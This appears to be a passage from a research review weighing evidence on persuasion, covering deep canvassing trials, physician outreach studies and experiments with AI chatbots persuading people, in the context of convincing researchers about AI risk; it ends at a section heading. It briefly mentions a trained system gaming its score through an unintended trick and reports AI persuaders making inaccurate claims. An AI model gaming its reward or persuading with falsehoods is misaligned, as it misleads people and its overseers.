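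The fund writes on AIGSI × AISGF that "when both sides have a chance to present their arguments, our side wins." Both sides had that chance during the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration, but neither won. One reader of the results took the skeptics' resistance as an extremely strong sign that the case for high risk isn't good enough, because the skeptics were intelligent, had excellent forecasting records and had little to lose by changing their minds. Another reader had pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record can't support the prediction. The first reader replied that this explains why the concerned side's arguments are long and complicated, but that such arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

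That is a fair reason for caution, but the skeptics' record on AI is not so impressive. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's forecasts on AI and other threats, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

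## Deep canvassing: doorstep conversations tested in field experiments

None of the programs that discussed AI risk with people had a comparison group that talked about something else, so their results can't show how much the discussion itself changed people's opinions. Political scientists have repeatedly made this comparison for deep canvassing, a ten-minute conversation in which people exchange personal stories. They have found that one conversation with a stranger can affect opinions for months, but the effect is small and seems to come more from the stories than from the arguments.

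### What happens at the door

Dave Fleischer of the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing after an election defeat. He and his canvassers went to the neighborhoods where they had lost most heavily and asked people why they had voted that way. According to INDY Week, the team had thousands of conversations in which none of their ideas about persuasion worked, until they found that telling personal stories and asking voters for theirs seemed to help.

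Suppose a canvasser knocks on the door of someone who opposes legal status for immigrants who came to the United States illegally as children. In the version tested in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020), the canvasser first asks what the voter thinks and what considerations they see on each side. The canvasser shows interest in the answer and doesn't criticize it, even if it is hostile to immigrants. Then the canvasser talks about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are one, and asks about the voter's experience with immigrants.

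The training put most weight on the next question, which asks the voter about a time someone showed them compassion when they really needed it. The voter might remember a neighbor who drove them to the hospital every week after an accident. The canvasser asks more questions about this, hoping the voter will make the connection to immigrants and say it aloud. The canvasser waits until after this exchange to correct common misconceptions and explain why they support more welcoming policies. At the end, the canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

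The question about compassion came out of about six weeks of trial and error. Canvassers also tried asking about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else, but felt that this did less to help voters understand what immigrants go through. Once the script was ready, every voter got the same questions. Deep canvassing is therefore very interactive but involves little tailoring beyond the examples voters supply. Another canvassing trial did fit its appeals to each voter's values.

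Kalla and Broockman say this might work because people resist persuasion to protect their self-image. Changing your mind means admitting you were wrong, and perhaps that someone has manipulated you. Arguments also invite replies. A voter who hears that immigrants are only a small share of the population can answer that they will still compete for jobs, but it is harder to think of a reply to a story about somebody's grandmother.

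### A fabricated study and a real one

In December 2014, Michael LaCour, a doctoral student, and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia University, reported in the journal *Science* that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters much more favorable to gay people for over a year. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, were impressed and launched their own pilot in May 2015. Noticeably fewer people agreed to take their survey than LaCour had reported. They called the survey firm they thought had done the work, but it had never heard of the project or of the employee they asked for. They then went back to LaCour's data. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) reports that voters' first answers had the same distribution as those in a 2012 national survey, and that their later answers looked like the first ones with random noise added.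 Four days after the call to the firm, Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025), he called his failure to check the original survey data a serious mistake.

Broockman and Kalla went ahead with a real trial in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and reported it in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). They mailed 68,378 registered voters invitations to what looked like an ordinary university opinion survey, then randomly assigned the 1,825 who responded to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Canvassers knocked on their doors, and 501 people across the two groups answered.

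Canvassers talked to the control group about recycling, which made the comparison fair. People who open the door to strangers probably differ from people who don't, and canvassers had to knock on doors in the control group too to find out who would open them.

In the real conversations, which took about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to relate it to transgender people's experiences. Three months later, these voters were still more accepting of transgender people than the recycling group. The difference was about 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale of warmth, slightly more than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. Canvassers who weren't transgender were effective too.

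The results on the law are weaker. In the first two follow-up surveys, the conversations had not changed support for the ban on discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question, and a difference then appeared. They had registered their reasoning before asking the new version, which helps, but a result that appears only after a change of wording deserves some caution. They also showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained, and by the three-month survey the advertisement's effect had worn off.

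### Arguments with and without stories

The Miami conversations contained stories, sympathetic listening, basic information and arguments, and the trial couldn't show which of them mattered. Kalla and Broockman's later work, three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the country, was partly an attempt to find out. (The total includes voters in the control groups, who talked about something else.)

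The first experiment took place in Tennessee and California in the months before the 2018 midterm elections. Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned voters to three groups. The first had the full conversation about unauthorized immigrants. The second had the same conversation without the exchange of stories. Canvassers still asked these voters for their opinions, corrected misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies, much as in ordinary political canvassing. The third had a one-minute conversation about an unrelated subject, such as housing.

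The full conversation had an effect of d = 0.08 on the average of 13 questions about immigrants and immigration policy. The conversation with arguments alone had an effect of 0.02, which Kalla and Broockman could not distinguish from zero. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, so the stories, or something that came with them, increased the effect.

Two details weaken the case against arguments. The data on the argument-only conversation are also consistent with an effect of up to about 0.06, so arguments may have a small effect. And the full conversation averaged 11 minutes, compared with 5 for the argument-only one, so voters may have responded partly to the extra time and attention. Kalla and Broockman reply that a longer conversation was no more effective in their second experiment. But both conversations in that experiment included a story, so it can't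 show what another six minutes of argument would have done. They also point out that if they had filled those minutes with more arguments, any failure could have been due to the particular arguments they chose.

Their second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, took place in four cities in 2016. In one version, canvassers told their own stories, asked for the voter's, and showed a video in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's restroom until other customers stepped in. In the other version, canvassers were instructed to show and discuss the video without exchanging personal stories. Only 12 percent of voters told one, compared with 69 percent in the first version. Both versions had an effect of 0.08. The experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference between them, but voters evidently don't have to tell their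 own story to change their minds.

In the third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories with voters by phone in the same four areas. This was about half as effective, although it was still clearly better than a call about something else. Kalla and Broockman compare their results with the Miami trial's, both for everyone who came to the door or phone and for those who stayed at least long enough to say what they thought of the policy:

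| Conversation | Average length | Effect on everyone reached (d) | Effect on those who began the conversation (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami trial, transgender people | about 10 minutes | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants, stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigrants, arguments only | 5 minutes | 0.02 (unclear) | 0.03 (unclear) |
| Transgender people, own stories and video | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 | 0.10 |
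| Transgender people, video story only | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In later experiments, the effects on everyone reached were at most half the size of Miami's. Kalla and Broockman think this is because the Miami canvassers belonged to organizations with years of practice, while their later partners had never done this kind of canvassing. The difference may also be partly luck, since small trials often overestimate an effect when they find one, and Miami had only about 250 people in each group.

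### How the trials avoided the problems of the AI risk interviews

Few of the voters invited to these trials took part. In the immigration experiment, 3.6 percent of the 217,600 people who got a letter filled in the first survey, which is similar to the response rates that Gates and Arkose got from machine learning researchers. But the voters had agreed only to answer questions online, and about 70 percent of those who came to the door for the full ten-minute conversation about immigration still finished it. The control group came from the same pool, so any unusual openness among people who fill in surveys would have affected both groups.

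Voters were also unlikely to be answering the surveys to please the canvasser. The surveys came from a university, did not mention canvassing and, in the experiments on transgender people, included dozens of questions about other subjects. Kalla and Broockman read voters' comments and asked canvassers, and found no sign that anyone had connected the surveys to the canvassing. If voters had only been giving the answers they thought a friendly visitor wanted, the conversations that used arguments alone should have worked just as well, but their effect was weak.

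Detecting effects this small took careful measurement. About 1,580 people answered the first follow-up on immigration, roughly 530 per group. By the formula 4/√n, an experiment of that size would usually detect only effects of 0.17 or more. But Kalla and Broockman adjusted for what voters had said in the first survey, combined several questions into each score, and averaged the scores across three follow-up surveys. They found an effect of 0.09 on opinions about policy, 3.89 times its standard error. The standard error was therefore about 0.023, and the minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.023, or about 0.065.

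With measurement that precise, an experiment on AI researchers could detect an effect of 0.08 with about 350 people per group, rather than the 900 it would need if first and last answers to a single question had a correlation of 0.8. In practice, it might need more than 350. Opinions on immigration are stable and consistent with one another, but the researchers in Field's survey gave answers about AI that were only weakly correlated, so averaging several of them would help less.

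### Turning 0.08 into people

An effect of 0.08 means the average person who had the conversation ended up more favorable than about 53 percent of the control group, instead of 50 percent. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, it would produce about three more supporters for every hundred people who opened the door.

The actual answers on immigration were similar. On average, 33 percent of those who had the full conversation strongly supported each of the more welcoming policies, compared with 29 percent of the control group. The share who supported them at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points, which is barely within the range chance could produce. So a good part of the effect came from people who would have been mild supporters becoming strong ones. Changing sides is the closest thing to conversion in these trials, and at most a few people in a hundred did so.

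Press coverage of the Miami trial said that the conversations had changed the attitudes of about one in ten voters. This is probably much the same result as the trial's effect of 0.22 standard deviations on people who began the conversation, expressed in other units. An effect of that size would move about nine people in a hundred across the middle of an evenly divided scale. That calculation leaves out people who declined to talk at the door, and it uses the most successful trial. The same calculation for everyone the canvassers reached in the immigration experiment gives three in a hundred.

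Campaigners can also get an impressive number by choosing a single question. People's Action, a progressive campaign group, reported that its deep canvassing produced eight new supporters per hundred conversations for including undocumented immigrants in programs such as Medicaid. That is equivalent to a d of about 0.2 on one of the policies the canvassers had discussed. An average over many questions will usually be lower.

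"One in ten changed" also leaves open how far they moved. If a conversation had an effect of 0.08 on agreement with Field's statement that catastrophic AI risks are overstated, the average would shift by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. That could be one researcher in ten moving a single step, from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree", and nobody else moving. If everyone who reported a lasting effect to Gates had moved a full step, the shift would be about five times as large. Either talking to researchers about AI works far better than talking to voters about immigrants, or many of those researchers meant a change smaller than a full step, or would have moved without the interview.

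Kalla and Broockman call their effects small by the standards of social psychology, and say that a campaign would need very many conversations to change public opinion noticeably. They add that a campaign might have no better choice, because most other door-to-door persuasion has no measurable effect. Someone trying to persuade a few hundred influential researchers is in a different position, since 3% of them would be about ten people.

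### Stories or listening?

Fleischer came to think that voters' own words were important. He told The Assembly that when his team called people back months later, they remembered only that the canvassers had been nice and what they themselves had said. But people may not remember the part of a conversation that changed their minds, and the video experiment had already suggested that voters could be persuaded without telling their own stories.

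Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested listening directly. Professional canvassers had ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigrants. They discussed whether these immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that states offer their own residents, according to Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds*. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practiced attentive, non-judgmental listening.

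The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. When the canvasser listened to people, they had a better opinion of the canvasser and thought harder about what they heard, but the story was just as effective without the listening.

This is surprising, because listening is usually thought to help persuade people by making them less defensive and more thoughtful. In this experiment it did both, but didn't persuade people any further. The experiment could have missed a small benefit. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 370 people, and a comparison of the two groups that heard the story would usually have detected a benefit of 0.12 or more after adjusting for earlier answers (again assuming a correlation of 0.8). That threshold is larger than the whole effect of the immigration canvass. Still, it seems unlikely that listening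 is the main reason deep canvassing works.

If voters are persuaded mostly by hearing a story, and don't have to tell one or feel heard, the need for a conversation is less obvious, since a story can be printed or filmed. However, a live canvasser told the story or discussed the video in every successful version, which kept people's attention and may have made the story more believable. None of these trials gave voters the same story to read or watch alone, so they are evidence about what to include in a persuasive conversation, not about whether conversation persuades better than text.

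The results also complicate Gates's idea that people are more open to persuasion when they have a good relationship with the persuader. Santoro and colleagues found that canvassers can greatly improve people's opinion of them without becoming more persuasive. But ten minutes of good listening may not amount to a relationship, and Gates's friendliness could have helped by getting researchers to stay for an hour and hear the whole argument.

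### How long the effects last

In the immigration experiment, the effect on policy opinions was 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 in the last survey, about four and a half months after the average conversation. The dip at one month is probably noise. Taken at face value, the numbers show that about 70 percent of the first-week effect remained in the last survey, after an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants. In the experiments about transgender people, Kalla and Broockman also showed voters an opposing advertisement, and the effects were nearly the same afterwards.

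A trial on jail policy was less encouraging. In *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, Brock-Petroshius describes more than 1,400 deep canvassing conversations with voters in mostly white neighborhoods of Los Angeles County, aimed at increasing support for a plan to jail fewer people. Half of the persuasive conversations discussed racism against Black people in the criminal justice system, and the other half left race out. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that both kinds increased support after one week. But the effects held up poorly once voters saw an opposing message, and they had faded by six months.

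The two sets of results may be compatible. Kalla and Broockman stopped measuring after an average of four and a half months, and the effects they found might have faded too by the sixth month. The topic could also matter, because a voter who has come to think better of immigrants can apply that feeling to many questions, while support for a particular jail plan may depend on beliefs about crime that an opponent can easily remind voters of.

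Kalla told Retraction Watch that he and Broockman had run at least nine or ten replications of one form or another since the Miami trial. Most of the positive evidence therefore comes from a small circle of researchers. After their experience with LaCour, Kalla and Broockman are unusually careful about checking and publishing data, but more trials by other people would be good, especially with follow-ups beyond six months.

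### Would this work on researchers?

How well these results apply to machine learning researchers depends on how much disagreement about AI risk resembles prejudice. The voters reported how they felt about a group of people and what they thought the government should do for that group. Someone can become friendlier to immigrants without learning new facts or changing any predictions. A researcher who doubts AI risk mostly disagrees about what future systems will do, and remembering a kind neighbor provides no evidence about whether people will be able to shut those systems down.

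Arguments may therefore be more persuasive about AI risk than they were about immigration, but their effect could still be small. The skeptical forecasters who spent eight weeks on the arguments about AI barely changed their minds.

Kalla and Broockman consider it an open question whether their method would work on subjects where personal stories are harder to find, such as climate change. Climate change, like AI risk, involves predictions about a complicated system and harm that is mostly in the future. Stories don't always work even on subjects where people have many of them, since an earlier door-to-door canvass on abortion failed to persuade voters.

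The comparison is closer here because researchers do have a self-image to protect. Someone who has spent ten years building AI systems may not want to hear that the work is dangerous. An approach that lets people change their minds without losing face could help. But participants in Santoro and colleagues' study became less defensive without being more persuaded, so making researchers comfortable is probably not enough to persuade them.

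It is also unclear what stories a persuader would tell. A researcher might describe a system they trained that learned to raise its score by an unintended trick. This story is personal, and it is also evidence, which is what researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot said they wanted. An imagined catastrophe is neither personal nor evidence. If stories persuade because they are hard to argue with, as Kalla and Broockman suggest, they may work less well on people who argue about technical claims for a living. Those people would be right to resist, since a single anecdote is weak support for a forecast about all advanced AI.

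Specialists differ from voters in what they already know. Some of the Miami voters apparently didn't know the word "transgender", and it is easier to influence an opinion someone has just formed. That can't fully explain why the conversations worked, because they also had an effect on views about immigration, which nearly everyone had heard about by the fall of 2018. The phone conversations worked on voters with more political knowledge as well as those with less. But even a well-informed voter is not an expert on immigration in the way a machine learning researcher is an expert on AI.

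The messenger may matter more with researchers for the same reason. The canvassers on immigration were 25 on average, had never done this kind of work, and succeeded whether or not they were immigrants. Voters had no reason to doubt a canvasser's personal story, but a researcher has good reason to doubt a stranger's claims about how neural networks behave. Even Hobbhahn, who knew the field, found professors dismissive.

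The weak effect of arguments alone is the result most relevant to Gates's interviews. Voters who heard only arguments could interrupt, object and ask questions, and canvassers had answers ready for common misconceptions, yet the conversations made no detectable difference. Being able to answer back is evidently not enough to make an argument persuasive. But these conversations lasted five minutes and the canvassers worked from a standard list, while Gates had up to an hour and could follow a researcher's objection through several replies. No doorstep experiment has tested a conversation like that.

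## Visits versus mailed leaflets: trials with physicians

Physicians resemble machine learning researchers more closely than voters do. Like the researchers, physicians have years of training, little spare time, and good reason to think they know their own work better than a visitor does. Since the early 1980s, health researchers have given some physicians advice on paper and others similar advice in person, then checked what they prescribed. Visits were much more effective than paper in an early American trial, but later studies have found a smaller advantage or, in several cases, none.

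### How a visit works

Drug companies have sent sales representatives, or "detailers", to doctors' offices for more than a century. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai of Harvard Medical School adapted the method to promote better prescribing instead of a product, and called it academic detailing. *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making* (Soumerai and Avorn, 1990) explains their techniques, which they learned partly from interviews with former sales representatives. It also cites a survey in which primary care doctors, despite their training, held beliefs about several drugs that matched the companies' claims more closely than the scientific evidence.

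Suppose a doctor often prescribes propoxyphene, a weak painkiller that can be addictive and is dangerous in overdose. The visitor, usually a pharmacist or another doctor, starts by asking why. Some doctors don't know how poorly the drug works, so the visitor goes through the evidence with them. Others already know but have patients who insist on a prescription. These doctors need something to tell the patient, not more evidence, and Soumerai and Avorn's team developed patient leaflets to help with problems like this.

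The visitor also raises the other side's best points before the doctor does. When the team wanted hospital doctors to switch from one antibiotic to another, it learned that many thought their usual drug was easier on the kidneys. The team brought up this belief and supplied references that contradicted it. Visitors repeat a few main points. They also propose a specific replacement, because people give up a habit more easily if they have something to do instead. On a return visit, they ask how the change went.

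The pharmacists in Avorn and Soumerai's first trial needed only about two days of formal training. They watched videotapes in which Avorn played hostile, indifferent and receptive doctors, and then practiced on one another.

### The 1983 trial

Avorn and Soumerai (1983), in *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*, tested the method on 435 doctors in Arkansas, New Hampshire, Vermont and Washington, D.C. They used insurance records to find doctors who prescribed a fair amount of at least one of three kinds of drug: propoxyphene, ineffective drugs for dementia and leg pain, and an antibiotic that worked but cost too much.

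They randomly assigned the doctors to three groups. The control group got nothing. A second group, of 132 doctors, got printed material by mail, including color brochures the team called "un-advertisements". The third group got the printed material and two visits from one of seven pharmacists. The team counted the tablets and capsules of these drugs that each doctor prescribed through Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes, in the nine months before and after.

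*Improving Drug Prescribing in Primary Care* (Soumerai, McLaughlin and Avorn, 1989) reports that, compared with the control group, the visited doctors cut their prescribing of these drugs by 14 percent and the doctors who were only mailed printed material cut theirs by 4 percent. The 4 percent reduction could easily be due to chance.

Ninety-two percent of the doctors in the visit group agreed to meet the pharmacist, compared with fewer than one in twenty of the machine learning researchers invited by Gates or Arkose. Avorn and Soumerai's results therefore cover nearly all the doctors they picked.

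### What prescription records can and can't show

This trial measured its outcome from insurance claims, so doctors couldn't inflate it out of politeness or by misremembering what they had done. Having a control group was just as important. Soumerai and colleagues describe a Florida program, run without one, that mailed doctors warnings about problems with particular patients' drugs. Doctors changed the treatment about half the time, close to the 51 percent in Gates's follow-up. But doctors often change a treatment that isn't going well, and some may have done so before the letter arrived. In Tennessee, an early study without a control group suggested that a mailed letter reduced the use of two risky antibiotics. When the same team later compared doctors who got a brochure with doctors who didn't, it found that prescribing had been falling sharply anyway and that the brochure made no detectable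 difference.

Prescription records don't show what doctors believe, and belief and behavior can change separately. Canadian doctors who received 14 weekly mailings about high blood pressure temporarily knew more about treating it, but did not treat it differently. In a Massachusetts clinic, doctors and nurses had agreed on how to treat strep throat but left about 10 percent of patients untreated. Computer reminders cut the share to 3 percent, but it went back up as soon as the reminders stopped. These clinicians had forgotten to do something they already believed in, and a visit may sometimes work as a reminder too.

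Papers, grant applications and job changes would be the nearest equivalent to prescription records for machine learning researchers. Counting them would avoid having to ask researchers whether a conversation had affected them. But a researcher publishes a few papers a year, while a doctor writes hundreds of prescriptions, so the counts would be much noisier. A researcher can also describe the same work in safety terms, as Hobbhahn noticed. Avorn and Soumerai checked for a similar problem by looking at whether doctors had replaced the discouraged drugs with other bad ones. They found only some increase in aspirin, which the pharmacists had recommended.

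### What the reviews found

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, has combined the results of many such trials. Its latest review of visits, O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues' *Educational outreach visits* (2007), covers 69 randomized trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. Its latest review of written materials, *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* (2020), covers 84 studies, 32 of them randomized. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (2025), by Rome, Dancel and colleagues, including Avorn, reviews 118 newer studies of visits and small-group sessions.

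| Review | Median gain | Middle half of results | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, prescribing only (O'Brien and colleagues) | 4.8 points | 3.0 to 6.5 | Main analysis excludes trials at high risk of bias |
| Printed material (Cochrane) | 4 points | 1 to 9 | Moderate certainty |
| Visits and small groups, newer studies (Rome and colleagues) | 4.0 points | 0.3 to 11.3 | The 36 studies at lowest risk of bias |

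These gains are in percentage points, so a gain of 4.8 means about five more patients in a hundred got the recommended treatment. The 14 percent in the 1983 trial is a relative change, which makes it look larger. If half of a doctor's patients are on the wrong drug, a 14 percent cut brings that share down to 43 percent, a gain of 7 points. The same cut yields a gain of under 3 points if only a fifth are on it.

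In the table, the median gain from printed material is nearly the same as that from visits, which is surprising because the 1983 trial found a large gap between them. But the reviews cover different trials, with different doctors, drugs and control groups, so the difference between the medians doesn't show how much a visit adds. Half of the randomized trials of printed material also had a risk of selection bias, and Cochrane considers it uncertain how printed material compares with other methods.

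Many of the visits were combined with other measures, such as computer alerts or reports on the doctor's own prescribing. Rome and colleagues found a median gain of 5.4 points for these combinations and 1.6 points for visits or group sessions alone. The difference could be due to chance, but a gain of 1.6 points gives little reason to think a conversation by itself reliably changes what doctors do.

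### Visits and paper in the same trial

Trials that compare visits with written material are more useful here, and their results are mixed. Rome and colleagues' review includes a British trial in which pharmacists visited some of 72 practices to talk about antidepressants, while the others got guidelines in the mail. The two groups prescribed similarly afterwards. Two Irish trials, each with 98 practices, mailed doctors a report on their own prescribing and also sent visitors to some of them. The visits made no significant difference to the use of antibiotics or heart drugs.

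These trials are especially relevant because the Irish reports were tailored to the reader. A conversation may add less when the text already addresses what that person does.

In Sri Lanka, by contrast, *Effect of a Brief Outreach Educational Intervention* (Senarathna, Buckley and colleagues, 2013) found that rural hospitals followed poisoning treatment guidelines more closely after receiving a short visit and a printed copy than after receiving a printed copy alone.

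A trial in Lisbon used visits close to what someone would design to test whether answering objections works. In *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*, Pinto, Heleno and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 38 practices, with 239 doctors, to two groups. All the doctors could read three new guidelines on a government website, and those in half of the practices also got three visits of 15 to 20 minutes. The visitor asked open questions about how the doctor prescribed, tailored the main points to the answers, responded to objections, and ended by encouraging the doctor to commit to a change.

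After 18 months, a stomach drug that the guidelines favored made up 46.3 percent of the visited doctors' prescriptions for drugs of its type, compared with 47.2 percent for the other doctors. The figures for a group of painkillers that the guidelines discouraged were 12.1 and 13.1 percent. Pinto and colleagues found no clear effect after one or six months either. They designed the trial to detect a difference of 5 points, so it could have missed a gain of two or three points.

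The team suspects that the wrong doctors volunteered. It approached 233 practices, most of which didn't reply or declined, and those that took part were already closer to the guidelines than the region as a whole. Self-selection can therefore hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. A program that talks mostly to researchers who already worry about AI would have the same difficulty showing that it changes minds.

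### What a visit adds besides conversation

Compared with a leaflet, a visit adds time, face-to-face contact, repetition, and answers fitted to the doctor, and it ensures that the doctor hears the message. In the Tennessee trial, only a third of the doctors seemed to have kept the brochure. Trials of mailed material measure the effect of sending a text, whether or not the doctor reads it, whereas Field measured the effect of reading one. Visits would probably lose some of their advantage over mail if every doctor read the leaflet.

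In *Predictors of physician prescribing change in an educational experiment* (1987), Soumerai and Avorn reanalyzed their first trial and found that doctors who got both visits changed their prescribing about twice as much as those who got one. The total time spent with the pharmacist made no difference. This suggests that a second visit matters more than a longer conversation, and that a single interview, however long, may be less effective than two. But the trial didn't randomly assign doctors to one visit or two. Doctors who made time for a second visit may have been more willing to change, and some visits may have run long because the doctor disagreed.

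The messenger seems to matter too. Besides mailing brochures, the Tennessee team sent a pharmacist to some doctors and experienced physicians to others. Each visit lasted less than 15 minutes and covered what was in the brochure. Prescriptions for the antibiotics fell by 34 percent among doctors who saw the pharmacist and by 54 percent among those who saw a physician. This fits Gates's view that a persuader should be something like a colleague. However, there was only one pharmacist, who had just graduated, and the team compared regions instead of randomizing individual doctors.

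A Norwegian trial comes closest to isolating the effect of individual attention. In *Academic Detailing Compared with Group Meetings to Change Drug Prescribing* (2024), Langaas, Salvesen and colleagues randomly assigned most areas of central Norway to one-on-one visits about diabetes drugs, group meetings with the same content, or nothing. The visits averaged 26 minutes and the meetings 46. The meetings included four or five doctors, who mostly watched a presentation and then asked questions.

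Over the following year, prescribing of metformin, the recommended first drug, rose by 5.9 percent after visits and 4.9 percent after meetings, and did not change in the control group. The difference between visits and meetings could easily be chance. Both increases may somewhat overstate the effect, because the visited groups included only doctors who had accepted a visit and signed a consent form. This bias affects the comparison between visits and meetings much less.

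Langaas and colleagues expected one-on-one visits to do better than group meetings because the visitor could adapt to each doctor. They suggest that their visitors may not have been skilled enough to find out what was holding a doctor back, or that 20 minutes was too short. Doctors in a group could also learn from one another. Insulin prescribing rose 19 percent after the meetings and only 3 percent after the visits, possibly because doctors who were nervous about insulin heard from colleagues who used it.

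Other evidence on one-on-one visits is slightly more favorable. In Rome and colleagues' review, 69 percent of the outcomes in trials of individual visits improved significantly, compared with 42 percent in the other trials. *Multifaceted and educational interventions to improve prescribing indicators* (2026) describes a study in which appropriate antibiotic use rose by 11.2 points with academic detailing, compared with 9.6 points with seminars and guidelines. The difference was well within the margin of error.

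### How much a prescription resembles a research agenda

These trials show that a short conversation can sometimes change what busy experts do. But the visitor and the doctor both want a healthy patient, and clinical research can often settle which drug is better. Nobody can show machine learning researchers comparable trial evidence that advanced AI could escape human control. The researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot complained about this lack of evidence.

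Changing a prescription is also much easier than changing research fields. A doctor who switches painkillers keeps the same job and can switch back the next week. Academic detailing is therefore a better model for giving advice fitted to a researcher's own work, as Arkose did, than for persuading someone that AI could cause human extinction.

Even in medicine, most of the changes were partial. In Tennessee, visits from physicians cut prescriptions for the unsuitable antibiotics by more than half, but the number of doctors who prescribed them at all fell by only 18 percent. Many doctors seem to have prescribed them less often without stopping. The effect also faded, from a 55 percent reduction in the first year to 29 percent in the second.

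The same team sent physicians to talk to doctors who prescribed a lot of diazepam (Valium) and give them a schedule for weaning patients off it. The visited doctors' overall prescribing fell no faster than that of doctors who got no visit. Diazepam is habit-forming, so even a fully persuaded doctor still had to deal with patients who wanted another prescription.

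## The same case as a conversation and as a text: trials with AI persuaders

A visit differs from a leaflet in so many ways that the medical trials can't isolate the effect of being able to reply. With an AI persuader, an experimenter can change fewer things at once. The same language model can argue for the same policy in a live chat or in one fixed message, on the same screen and in the same survey. It can also hold thousands of conversations, enough to detect small differences.

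The largest trial of this kind found that a chat was more persuasive than a short message by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Three smaller trials found no advantage for conversation. Participants in all four were ordinary adults who took paid surveys about politics, and most answered the final questions within minutes of the chat or message.

### A chat against a 200-word message

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their answer in writing. Most then chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 positions on subjects such as housing, health care and immigration.

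A chat could last from two to ten turns, with one message from each side per turn. People could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

In two of the experiments, some people read a persuasive 200-word message instead of talking with the AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41 percent) more persuasive in conversation than in its message. With GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the advantage was 3.60 points (52 percent). These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10, so a text that takes a minute to read had about two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

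A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of the conversations with GPT-4o remained, or roughly 4 points. This measures only how much of the conversations' own effect remained, so it doesn't show whether their lead over the message lasted.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether giving the model information about the person made it more persuasive. In some chats, the team gave the model the person's first rating and the reasons they had typed. In others, the team used such details, along with age, politics and other traits, to train the model or to pick the most promising of several replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1. By comparison, two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points.

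This is evidence against the idea that a persuader needs to study each person beforehand. It is weaker evidence about whether replying to objections matters, since even a model with no advance information could respond to what the person typed.

### More conversation or more information?

The chat may have been more persuasive because a nine-minute conversation can hold far more information than 200 words. Several of the results suggest this. The team gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, and the most persuasive set told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models with these instructions moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions modeled on deep canvassing, which had the model draw out the person's views before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

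That looks like the reverse of what Kalla and Broockman found in door-to-door canvassing, where arguments without stories had almost no effect. But their canvassers had only a short list of points to make, while the newest GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to share. And Kalla and Broockman waited at least several days before asking voters what they thought.

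Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the conversations would have needed 10 to 12 more claims than the messages to account for the whole gap. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, though that average includes many weaker models. So information could explain much of the conversation's advantage, but probably not all of it unless GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 made far more claims than average. The rate is uncertain because the instructions changed other things besides the number of claims. A third group that read a longer text, with as many claims as a typical conversation, would have helped show how much of the gap came from the extra claims.

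Another AI model, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. For the newest GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more convincing. An honest persuader's main disadvantage may be running out of claims sooner. This could be a problem with AI risk, where there is little direct evidence.

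### Trials in which conversation did not win

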